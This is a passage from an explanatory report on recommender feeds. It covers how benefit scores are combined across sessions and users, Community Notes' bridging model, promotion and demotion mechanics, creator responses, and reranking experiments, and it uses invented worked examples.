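A benefit score rates one post for one user. To build a good feed, a platform has to combine these scores, first across everything a user sees in a session and then across all users. Simply adding them up can give the wrong answer in both cases.

### Why a session is not the sum of its posts

Suppose post A, an exercise video, is the most beneficial post for our user with the sore back, and 19 other videos of the same exercise score almost as well. A feed that ranks posts by their separate scores will show her all 20. Each score is right for someone who hasn't seen the other videos, but she will have learned the exercise after one or two.

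*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) gives the example of a song that a listener enjoys less with each repeat, but enjoys more again after hearing other music for a while. A feed can account for this by lowering a post's score for each similar post the user has seen recently, then letting the score recover. Switching to a different topic also helps with repetition, but it doesn't help once the user has lost interest in the whole session, as in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

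Users also take in only a few of the posts a feed offers. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that a system that accounts for this limit will recommend a more varied set. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that our user wants a back exercise tonight and a 40% chance that she wants a recipe, and she will watch only one of ten videos. Scored separately, each exercise gets 0.6 and each recipe 0.4, so exercises take all ten places, leaving a 40% chance that she finds nothing she wants. Nine exercises and one recipe have a lower total score, 5.8 instead of 6, but always include something she wants.

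*Finding a Collective Set of Items* (2014) expresses this in a general way by multiplying each item's value by a weight that depends on where the item ranks among the person's favourites in the set. If the favourite has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, only the best item counts. If all the weights are equal, the result is a plain sum. Most sessions probably fall between these two cases.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) describes a point, different for each user, beyond which more unfamiliar content brings no further gain or makes things worse. A platform that looks only at averages can miss this. However, the signs the paper suggests for measuring the gain, such as whether the user continues the session, are themselves forms of engagement.

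The evidence on order is mixed. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers, where users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never appeared higher than fifth. But in a study for *SILC* (2026), a paper on delivering short videos, shuffling the videos within each batch made no difference to how engaging people found a session. The 44 participants each watched two ten-minute sessions, one of them shuffled. Perhaps order matters mainly when users stop before reaching the lower posts, because someone who watches a whole batch sees the same videos in any order.

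Order can also affect how people remember a session. *PREFAB* (2026) describes the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, rather than by its average. A platform might get better ratings for a session by saving its best video for last, without showing better videos. Most research on the rule concerns single, distinct experiences, so the rule may apply less well to an hour of unrelated clips.

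### Subtracting the value of the time used

Kleinberg and colleagues subtract the same cost, W, for every item a user views. Posts vary in length, so a platform could charge for minutes instead:

net benefit = (d₁ × v₁ + d₂ × v₂ + …) − w × minutes

Here v is the benefit a post would have by itself, d is the share of that benefit that remains after repetition and fatigue, and w is the benefit per minute of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.

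Suppose each exercise video has a score of 4 and lasts two minutes, each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, and our user's time is otherwise worth 0.5 a minute. (These numbers are invented.)

| Videos watched | Sum of separate scores | Benefit after repetition | Value of time used | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
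| 4 | 16 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The sum of the videos' separate scores keeps rising, but the net benefit stops rising after two videos and falls after three. If the user is watching at midnight and would otherwise get sleep worth 1.5 a minute, each video displaces 3 units of benefit from sleep, so only the first is worth watching.

Subtracting a penalty for viewing time can also change the order of a feed. If w is 0.5 per minute, a ten-minute documentary with a benefit of 5 has a net benefit of 0, while a one-minute clip with a benefit of 3 has a net benefit of 2.5, so the clip ranks higher.

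Measuring w is hard because nobody sees what a user would have done instead. Experiments that take people off an app address this by comparing the app with whatever replaces it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments before the 2020 US election. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks reported a small improvement in emotional state, of 0.060 standard deviations. Business Today (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other smartphone apps.

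So w is often the value of another feed, which is a low bar. If each platform compares its app only with rival apps, all of them can seem worthwhile to a user even when sleep would be better for them. A platform could set a higher bar by asking users what they wish they had done with the time.

### Weighted sums and minimum thresholds

The formula above gives each post a single value, v, but a post can be good in several ways. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. That is often reasonable, since a slightly dull lesson can be worth watching for what it teaches.

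A weighted average works less well for safety. Suppose a miracle-cure clip scores 0.9 for enjoyment and 0.2 for safety, while post A scores 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the clip averages 0.55 and post A averages 0.50, so the clip ranks higher. A minimum safety score of 0.5 would exclude the clip however enjoyable it was.

Raising the weight on safety to 0.6 would also put post A first, by 0.54 to 0.48. But the higher weight applies to the whole scale, so it would also penalise a delightful video that scores 0.85 on safety relative to a dull one that scores 1, even if both are safe enough. A threshold affects only scores low enough to matter.

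A threshold of 0.5 excludes a post that scores 0.49 and admits one that scores 0.51, though the difference may only be classifier error. Requiring every post to reach a minimum score for knowledge would also exclude jokes. It makes more sense to apply this minimum to a session, for example by including at least two informative posts in every 20, and to use thresholds for individual posts only for a few serious risks.

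A platform that uses a weighted sum still has to decide how much of one value to give up for another. Stray and colleagues note that entertaining posts may meet a user's short-term needs, while informative ones bring benefits later. The weights therefore determine how much immediate enjoyment the platform will trade for later knowledge.

### Three users and two policies

Suppose a platform has to choose between two ranking policies, P and Q, for three users. The benefits in this example are also invented.

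| | Minutes a day | Policy P | Policy Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| User 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| User 3 | 100 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average by user | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average by time | | −0.275 | 0.3 |
| Worst-off user | | −0.5 | 0.3 |

P wins if each user counts equally. Q wins if each minute counts equally, because P's average is then (10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.5) ÷ 120 = −0.275. Q also wins if the platform counts only the worst-off user.

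The choice between the two averages depends partly on what the numbers measure. If −0.5 is the effect on user 3's whole day, it already includes all 100 minutes, and weighting it by time would count them twice. If it is the effect of each minute, the total benefit is −33 under P and 36 under Q, and an average by user hides most of the harm. A platform can make this choice without noticing when it decides how to sample for surveys, because sampling views at random gives the most weight to heavy users and sampling accounts at random weights everyone equally.

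The platform also has to decide how to count people who leave. If user 3 quits under policy P, the average for the remaining users rises to 0.85, and the platform appears to have improved. If quitting leaves user 3 as well off as doing something else, their benefit counts as 0, and the fair average for P is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.57. That is still higher than Q's average by user, but this figure depends on user 3 actually managing to quit.

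A worst-off rule protects people like user 3, but it ignores everyone else. It would reject a policy that gave users 1 and 2 a benefit of 5 each if user 3 got 0.29 instead of 0.3. It is also very sensitive to estimation errors. If a million users each truly get 0.3 and the platform's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate will be about −0.7. A platform could instead use the average benefit of the worst-off 5% of users. Preferably, it would choose those users from one set of surveys and measure their benefit with another, so that it doesn't just select the largest errors.

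### What personalisation can and cannot solve

Users 1 and 2 do better under P and user 3 does better under Q, so a personalised feed can give each user the better policy. The benefits are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The average by user rises to 0.67 and the average by time to 0.39, while the worst-off user still gets 0.3. This arrangement does at least as well as P or Q under every rule, so the rules no longer conflict.

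The problem returns when users have to share something, such as a classifier. A civility classifier that demotes harsh comments may improve most people's feeds. But *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such classifiers disproportionately flagged comments about encounters with racism. Anyone who wanted to read those comments would lose them, whatever their personal settings. The predictions about users can cause the same problem. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a shared recommender mathematically and describes cases in which majority users get their favourite items, while minority users get, at best, the popular items they like most.

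Creators also compete for limited reach. If every user's best feed features the same well-known physiotherapist, an equally good newcomer gets no viewers. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text by different authors on Bluesky's custom feeds. In 33% of the matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts the feed had shown before got more exposure. None of the 304 tested differences in media or post type had a significant effect. Readers lose little when they see one copy instead of another, so an average over readers would barely reflect the loss to the author whose copy was left out.

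Personalisation also doesn't protect people outside the feed. *Recommending With, Not For* lists the people a post is about, such as a community in a news story, among those affected. If post B falsely accuses a nurse at the local hospital, the nurse can't avoid the harm by changing their own feed. The platform has to decide how to weigh effects on creators and third parties against benefits to viewers.

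### Comparing one user's scale with another's

All these averages rely on 0.3 meaning the same for each user. Economists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to compare different people's utilities, meaning numbers for how well off they are. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 statement that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that utilities can be compared and added up across people.

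Survey ratings are hard to compare across users. One person gives 5 to anything they enjoy, while another saves 5 for a few videos a year. A common remedy is to normalise the ratings, for example by rescaling each user's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. Suppose three users rate two versions of a feed.

| | Version R | Version S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
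| User 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| User 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Average rating | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Average after normalising | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Normalising reverses the result because it treats each user's preference as equally strong. This is a useful correction if user 1 just tends to use the ends of the scale. But if version R is making user 1 ill and the others hardly notice the difference, normalising hides the harm to user 1, which is the most important fact in the table. *Finding a Collective Set of Items* notes that some people have strong preferences and others hardly care, but the ratings alone can't show whether user 1 has a strong preference or just uses the scale differently.

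Another method subtracts each user's average rating from their individual ratings, which hides how well off each user is overall. A user whose ratings are 1, 2 and 3 then looks the same as one whose ratings are 3, 4 and 5, which matters when a company is deciding whose feed to fix first.

One person's scale can also shift. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, people who had been interviewed about the feed they wanted gave lower ratings to every feed, including the comparison feed. The interview may have made them harder to please, or it may have helped them see how poor their feeds were. Normalising would remove the shift in both cases, but in the second it would discard a more accurate judgement.

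*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that people's utilities are comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit. It shows that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences about risky choices all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. Normalising therefore still compares people, because it assumes that the distance between a person's worst and best options is worth the same for everyone.

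A platform could use a more meaningful unit, such as the minutes of free time a user would give up for a better feed. But a minute is worth more to a parent with two jobs than to someone who is bored, just as a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

Another approach, the Nash social welfare function, multiplies people's gains over a baseline instead of adding them. For a feed, the baseline could be not opening the app. If user 1's scale doubles, the product doubles for every policy and the policies' ranking stays the same, so the method needs no common unit across users. It works only for policies that leave nobody below the baseline, so a platform would have to reject policy P first.

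### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Many ratings reflect a person's politics as well as their tendency to give high or low scores. Community Notes, a feature of X, has to deal with both. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This approach is called bridging, and Community Notes is its best-known example, though it selects notes rather than the posts in a feed.

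Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, using the feature's original name. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is, apart from its appeal to a particular viewpoint. This is the note's score.
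- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

This resembles splitting benefit into an overall mean, a user effect, a post effect and a user-by-post effect, except that only viewpoint can make a note suit some users better than others. The system infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

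The system finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times as heavy for μ and the two i terms as for the positions. The model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, and a note gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints rate it well. In the original version, a note scoring at least 0.40 appeared publicly, one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

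Here are two invented notes on a post about the hospital vote. Each rater is at +1 or −1 and has μ + iᵤ = 0.3.

| | Score (iₙ) | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Rating from +1 side | Rating from −1 side | Average if 90% of raters are on the +1 side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the agenda | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Attacks the council | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.81 |

The model selects the link to the agenda, whereas a simple average would select the attack because most raters are on the side that likes it.

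To test the method, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be favourable. The team also used that survey to choose the model, so the 41% figure probably overstates its effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

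### Notes that wait for ratings

The penalties also make the score depend on how many people have rated a note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that in the current system a note effectively starts with about nine ratings of zero:

score = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is how far they exceed, on average, what the model predicts from the raters' generosity and viewpoints. A note with an r of 0.8 reaches 0.40 after nine ratings, but one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. This form of shrinkage keeps X from publishing a note just because a few of the author's friends liked it.

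The drawback is delay. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other requirement and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. A favourable rating can even stop a note from being published. If a generous rater shares the note's viewpoint, the model may predict a rating of 0.9, so a 1 exceeds the prediction by only 0.1 and lowers the average.

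Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if, on each of eight measures, its ratings are at least as strong as those of several previously published notes. The measures include support and opposition from each side. Comparing notes on each measure separately avoids having to decide how much support from one side makes up for opposition from the other. The rule also has safeguards, such as a minimum amount of support. In a simulation on past data, it would have published 35,945 extra notes, and raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published.

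Small language communities have fewer raters, so their notes wait longer. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek publication rate to 11.7%.

### What bridging leaves out

The model can only bridge divisions it can represent. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second division to the model wouldn't by itself get the most disputed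 notes published, because their scores stay low. X would have to decide whether a note should bridge both divisions or only one.

Agreement can also reflect pressure to conform. In September 2022 Twitter began tying people's ability to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, so the new rule may not explain all of the change. But when people are rewarded for agreeing, their agreement isn't independent evidence that a note is good.

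Content isn't necessarily beneficial just because people genuinely agree on it. *Bridging Systems* (2023) warns that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that a feed based on broad approval could fill up with cat videos. It also discusses the view that some divides should not be bridged, such as those with groups that reject human rights.

Bridging can also overlook what matters most to each group. Revel and colleagues imagine a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. A bridging feed would fill up with posts about him. Ranking by total approval can instead shut out the smaller group. If 60 people like one set of ten posts and 40 people like another, the first set takes all ten places in the feed.

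One solution is to require a minimum level of representation. In a feed with ten places, whenever at least a tenth of users all like the same post, at least one of those users must like something in the feed. The platform can maximise any score it wants as long as it meets this requirement. Meeting it could make a bridging feed lose nine-tenths of its score in the worst case, but the loss is at most a fifth if users fall into two groups, each with a post that all its members like.

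Revel and colleagues tried this on comments about campus protests, choosing eight at a time. They scored each comment by its approval rate in whichever political group liked it least. When they chose by that score alone, 15% of participants approved of none of the chosen comments. Adding the representation rule reduced this to 4% and lowered the score by only about 6%. But many of the approvals were predictions by Remesh, the platform that had collected the comments, and the researchers rearranged old comments instead of testing a live feed.

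The rule still doesn't help very small groups. A video about a spinal condition that affects one person in a thousand would not make a shared list of ten, and its bridging score would be low because most people have no use for it. A personalised feed can show it to the few people who need it, as long as the platform doesn't require broad approval for every post.

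## Turning a benefit score into promotion and demotion

A platform could use a benefit score at several stages of its recommender system, and a wrong score does more damage at some stages than at others.

### Where the score can act

The platform can start by changing which posts become candidates for ranking. X uses people's past activity to find posts by strangers, so a user who has never interacted with an exercise video may have none among her candidates, and changing the weights in the ranking formula can't promote one. The platform could add a separate search for posts with high benefit scores. A score that is too high does little harm here, because the post still has to be ranked against the others. But if a score is too low, the post may never be ranked, and the platform gets no answers or clicks that would reveal the mistake.

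The ranking formula can add the benefit score as a weighted term. An error in the benefit score then changes the post's ranking score by the error times the weight. At a weight of 0.5, a benefit score that is 0.2 too high raises the ranking score by 0.1, which changes the order only among posts with similar ranking scores.

Weights can also differ between kinds of post. X normally gives predicted replies a weight of 5, but 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In the three-post example, that change would put the angry clip last even without a benefit score, but it would also lower the score of a calm, accurate post about the hospital vote.

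A platform can demote a post by multiplying its final score by a number below 1. Higher scores lose more points this way, so a post demoted by mistake loses the most points with the users who were most likely to respond to it. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says the strength of a demotion can depend on how confident the company's systems are and how often the author has broken the company's rules. If the largest cut is 50% and the platform scales it by the classifier's confidence, a post keeps 55% of its score when the classifier is 90% sure and 70% when it is 60% sure. A small error in the confidence estimate then changes the score only slightly, whereas with a fixed cut-off it could determine whether the post is demoted at all.

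Multipliers have the reverse of their intended effect on negative scores. For example, halving −2 gives −1, which promotes the item instead of demoting it. X's code avoids this by first mapping all negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, in their original order.

A stronger measure is to make a post ineligible for recommendation, so the feed shows it only to the author's followers. Some rules on AI-made content work this way. X applies 26 checks only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some use classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also flag more legitimate posts. A post that wrongly fails a check loses all its recommendations, however well it ranked. This hurts newcomers most, since a clinic with 200 followers loses nearly all its potential audience, while one with two million can still reach many people.

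Finally, the platform can insert posts up to a quota. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place. A platform could similarly reserve up to two of 35 places for posts with high benefit scores. If the scores were worthless, the user would lose only those two places. The quota should be a maximum, because always filling both places would mean inserting poor posts on days when there were no good ones.

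### Adding benefit to the three posts

Suppose the platform gives the three posts benefit scores for our user with the sore back and adds 0.5 × benefit to the formula.

| Post | Engagement score | Benefit score | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, physiotherapy exercise | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| B, angry political clip | 0.98 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| C, AI-generated cooking clip | 0.82 | 0.4 | 1.02 |

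Post A moves from last place to first. It trails B by 0.33 on engagement and leads by 0.7 on benefit, so it passes B at a benefit weight of 0.33 ÷ 0.7, or 0.47. By the same method, A passes C at 0.43 and C passes B at 0.53.

| Weight on benefit | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.43 | B, C, A |
| 0.43 to 0.47 | B, A, C |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | A, B, C |
| Above 0.53 | A, C, B |

A weight of 0.4 leaves the feed exactly as it was, while 0.55 gives the user the order she would choose on reflection.

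Small errors in the score can also change the order. If A's benefit score were 0.75 instead of 0.8, B would come first at a weight of 0.5. If the errors in the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the platform would put B above A about 39% of the time. That standard deviation is optimistic, given how poorly platforms predict survey answers. The mistake matters because A and B have similar totals for opposite reasons, so swapping them puts a post with a benefit of 0.1 above one with 0.8.

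A heavier weight would separate A from B more reliably, but it would also make errors in the benefit score more likely to put other posts in the wrong order. If two posts have equal true benefit but engagement scores of 0.9 and 0.8, errors of the same size reverse their order 8% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and 36% at a weight of 2.

### Choosing the weight

Employees usually choose weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out mathematically which weights would be best for a user. In their model, two posts compete for first place, and one of them is better for the user on reflection. The platform has several signals, such as predicted likes and predicted survey answers, and each has two relevant properties. Its faithfulness is how much higher the signal is, on average, for the better post than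 for the worse one. Its variance is how much the prediction is off by chance because the platform has limited data. If the errors in different signals are independent, the better post is most likely to come first when each weight is proportional to

faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.08, and predicted likes have a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 5 for survey answers and 10 for likes, so likes should get twice the weight. If the platform collected enough extra survey answers to halve the variance of those predictions, the two should get equal weight. Surveys can therefore deserve a modest weight until the platform has more answers, even when they are the better measure of benefit.

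The researchers tried this on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and valued the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with love. By this measure, weights that accounted for noise produced more value than weights that ignored it, and more than Facebook's own weights for the six reactions. The links ranked highest by the noise-adjusted weights also contained less misinformation. The misinformation result is more convincing, because people can love a false story and the misinformation data came from fact-checkers. But the researchers reordered old links and did not show anyone the new order.

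Another approach is to ask what a quality or benefit score adds to engagement. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, starts with an outcome the platform wants to predict. Cunningham uses retention, but the outcome could be how users judge their feed a month later. If everything follows bell curves and is measured in standard deviations, the best prediction uses weights in the ratio

quality weight ÷ engagement weight = (q − c × e) ÷ (e − c × q)

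Here e and q are the correlations of engagement and quality with the outcome, and c is their correlation with each other. Suppose e is 0.3 and q is 0.1. If engagement and quality are uncorrelated, quality should get a third as much weight as engagement. This fraction rises to a half if c is −0.2 and falls to a seventh if c is 0.2. Quality should therefore get more weight where engaging posts tend to be low in quality. Many of the platform staff who spoke to Cunningham and colleagues had found this pattern, and several had found it to be stronger for political and health posts.

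These formulas find the best weights for a single goal. A platform that wants both engagement and benefit must also decide how much of one to give up for the other. Cunningham's model describes the possible trade-offs. The next table assumes that engagement and benefit are unrelated and measured on the same scale, and compares each feed with one that picks posts at random.

| Weight on benefit (engagement = 1) | Share of the largest possible engagement gain | Share of the largest possible benefit gain |
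| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 45% | 89% |

The first increase in the weight on benefit loses little engagement, because it mostly swaps posts that were nearly tied on engagement. A platform that has never counted benefit could get about a quarter of the possible benefit gain by giving up 3% of the engagement gain. Each further increase loses more engagement. A platform could produce its own version of this table by giving random groups of users different weights for several months and surveying them all.

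### When the recommender learns from the change

A new weight changes what people see, and their reactions become the data for later rankings. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model this loop mathematically and find that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. A field experiment published in June 2026 suggests that a similar loop can reverse a change meant to help users.

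In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The company randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the sleep clips' scores for these users. The bonus stopped once a user's feed had included one of the clips. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 users outside it.

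| Time spent on the app | During the campaign | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | About +4% to +7% for eight weeks |
| In total | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear difference |

People who were more likely to see a clip reminding them to sleep stayed up watching for longer. About 18% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2% of the others. Among people who never opened the app in those hours, the two groups spent the same amount of time on it, which is good evidence that the bonus caused the difference.

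Luo and colleagues propose that the campaign taught the recommender something about its users.

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate.
2. The bonus put a celebrity clip into these users' feeds, and their reactions supplied the missing evidence.
3. The system updated its estimates. After the bonus ended, it continued to recommend related videos, and users watched more.

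Several findings fit this explanation. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of recommendations, and categories generally gained more if they had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose, did not change. That counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers could see what the system recommended but not what it had learned. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign, while games' share rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the system had learned that users like celebrity videos. Staying up later could also have changed the mix by itself, if people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. If the explanation is right, the changes should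 be largest for users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. The study also measured time on the app rather than sleep, so it does not show how much harm the extra viewing did.

A benefit term could fail in the same way. If the platform promotes post A and our user watches it to the end, the engagement model may learn that she watches fitness videos and fill next week's feed with ones that are hard to stop watching. To prevent this, engineers could leave reactions to promoted posts out of the engagement model's training data and use only the survey answers. They would also need to keep a comparison group for months, since the effects of one boosted clip lasted for weeks.

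A demoted post collects too few survey answers to correct a wrong score. A platform could show a small random sample of demoted posts at their normal rank, leaving out any that might be dangerous, and survey the people who see them.

### How creators respond

Ranking also affects what people post. Clementson (2026) calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Ranking rewards some messages, people notice which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everybody. An experiment could therefore find that a ranked feed doesn't change its viewers' opinions even while ranking makes the available posts worse.

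This is a good argument about what experiments can miss. In a typical test, a small share of users gets a new ranking. Creators post the same things to everyone and see the combined response, so they have little reason to change, and any change would reach users with either ranking. However, the fact that an experiment can't detect an effect isn't evidence that the effect is large. Clementson opens with two experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram and one on X, and both measured viewers. To measure creators' responses, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or communities, or vary how it ranks different creators' posts.

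Other sources provide some evidence that creators respond to changes in ranking. In 2018 Facebook changed its weights to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to leaked documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, European political parties felt strongly that this had forced them to be more negative. BuzzFeed's chief executive warned Facebook that the change encouraged people to produce divisive content. These people knew what they were posting and why, but they also had an interest in blaming Facebook.

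*From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research on how people learn what to share. Users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts get likes even when they are inaccurate, and sharing such posts can become a habit. This supports Clementson's claim that people learn from the response to their posts. The research concerns likes rather than ranking, but a post that ranks higher has more chances to get likes.

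The supply of posts can also change without any creator learning anything. In 2019 Facebook found that people based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere. Cunningham believes that such copying drove good creators away from Facebook, which would have lowered the average quality of posts without any individual creator getting worse.

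Ranking by benefit could improve the supply through the same process, if physiotherapists saw that careful demonstrations reached more people and made more of these demonstrations. But creators may find it easier to raise the score than the benefit. Milli and colleagues model this with two creators who can each put effort into raising their signals. Both put in the same amount, so the user sees the same order as before and the effort is wasted. Less is wasted when signals are hard to fake. This result depends on assuming that effort doesn't change how good a post is and that both creators find faking equally easy. The order could change if one clinic refused to exaggerate, because it would fall behind a clinic that did.

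Banning a trick can make it more rewarding for anyone who gets round the ban. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, calls this the "gravity well" problem in its presentation *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*. Suppose ten creators share a million views by posting fake cures, and a new rule stops nine of them. If the ranking formula still favours fake cures, the tenth could get most of the million. The rule works better if the platform also changes the ranking weights that favour fake cures.

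### Why a score gets worse as a platform relies on it more

Even if creators don't change their posts, a score becomes less reliable when a platform selects only the highest-scoring ones. In an invented example, a benefit score is accurate for all but ten of 10,000 posts. Those ten promote miracle cures persuasively, and they score higher than all the others despite a true benefit of 0.1.

| Posts selected | Miracle cures among them | Average true benefit of the others | Average true benefit overall |
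| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1,000 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.595 |
| Top 100 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Top 10 | 100% | – | 0.1 |

Selecting posts more strictly by benefit score helps at first, because it removes mediocre posts. Past some point it does harm, because the posts with the very highest scores are the ones scored incorrectly. Increasing the weight on benefit has a similar effect, because posts then need higher benefit scores to reach the top of the feed.

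Cunningham describes a version of this problem in which readers know that some publishers lie. Let s be how much a reader would gain from an article if its headline were true, and suppose a false headline gives the reader nothing. Honest publishers use only true headlines, while dishonest ones can invent any headline they like. They crowd into the most appealing kinds until readers become too suspicious to click on those any more often than on duller ones. Below some level k, every headline is true. Above it, the share that is false is

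(s − k) ÷ s

Half of the headlines are false when s is twice k, and three-quarters are false when s is four times k. A reader's average gain is therefore s × (k ÷ s), which equals k. Once s exceeds k, ranking headlines by how good they look brings readers no further benefit.

Facebook found a similar pattern in a 2020 internal analysis. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". A single badly chosen weight can also do a lot of damage. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its researchers later found that the weight on anger had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

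One safeguard is to cap the score, so that posts above a certain level all get the same credit. In the example, the platform could treat the top 100 posts as equal and pick ten of them at random. On average, the selection would include one miracle cure instead of ten, and the average benefit would rise from 0.1 to 0.73. However, the platform could no longer favour an excellent post over a very good one, and the cap works only while fakes are rare. If creators noticed that miracle cures scored well and made 50 of them, half of the top 100 would be fakes, and the platform would need a better score.

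## What happened when feeds were reranked

The most direct way to test how a ranking change affects people is to apply it to randomly chosen users and compare them with others. Most of these experiments have looked at affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

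### The 2020 studies on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers tested several changes to the feed. Some users got a roughly chronological feed, some saw fewer reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

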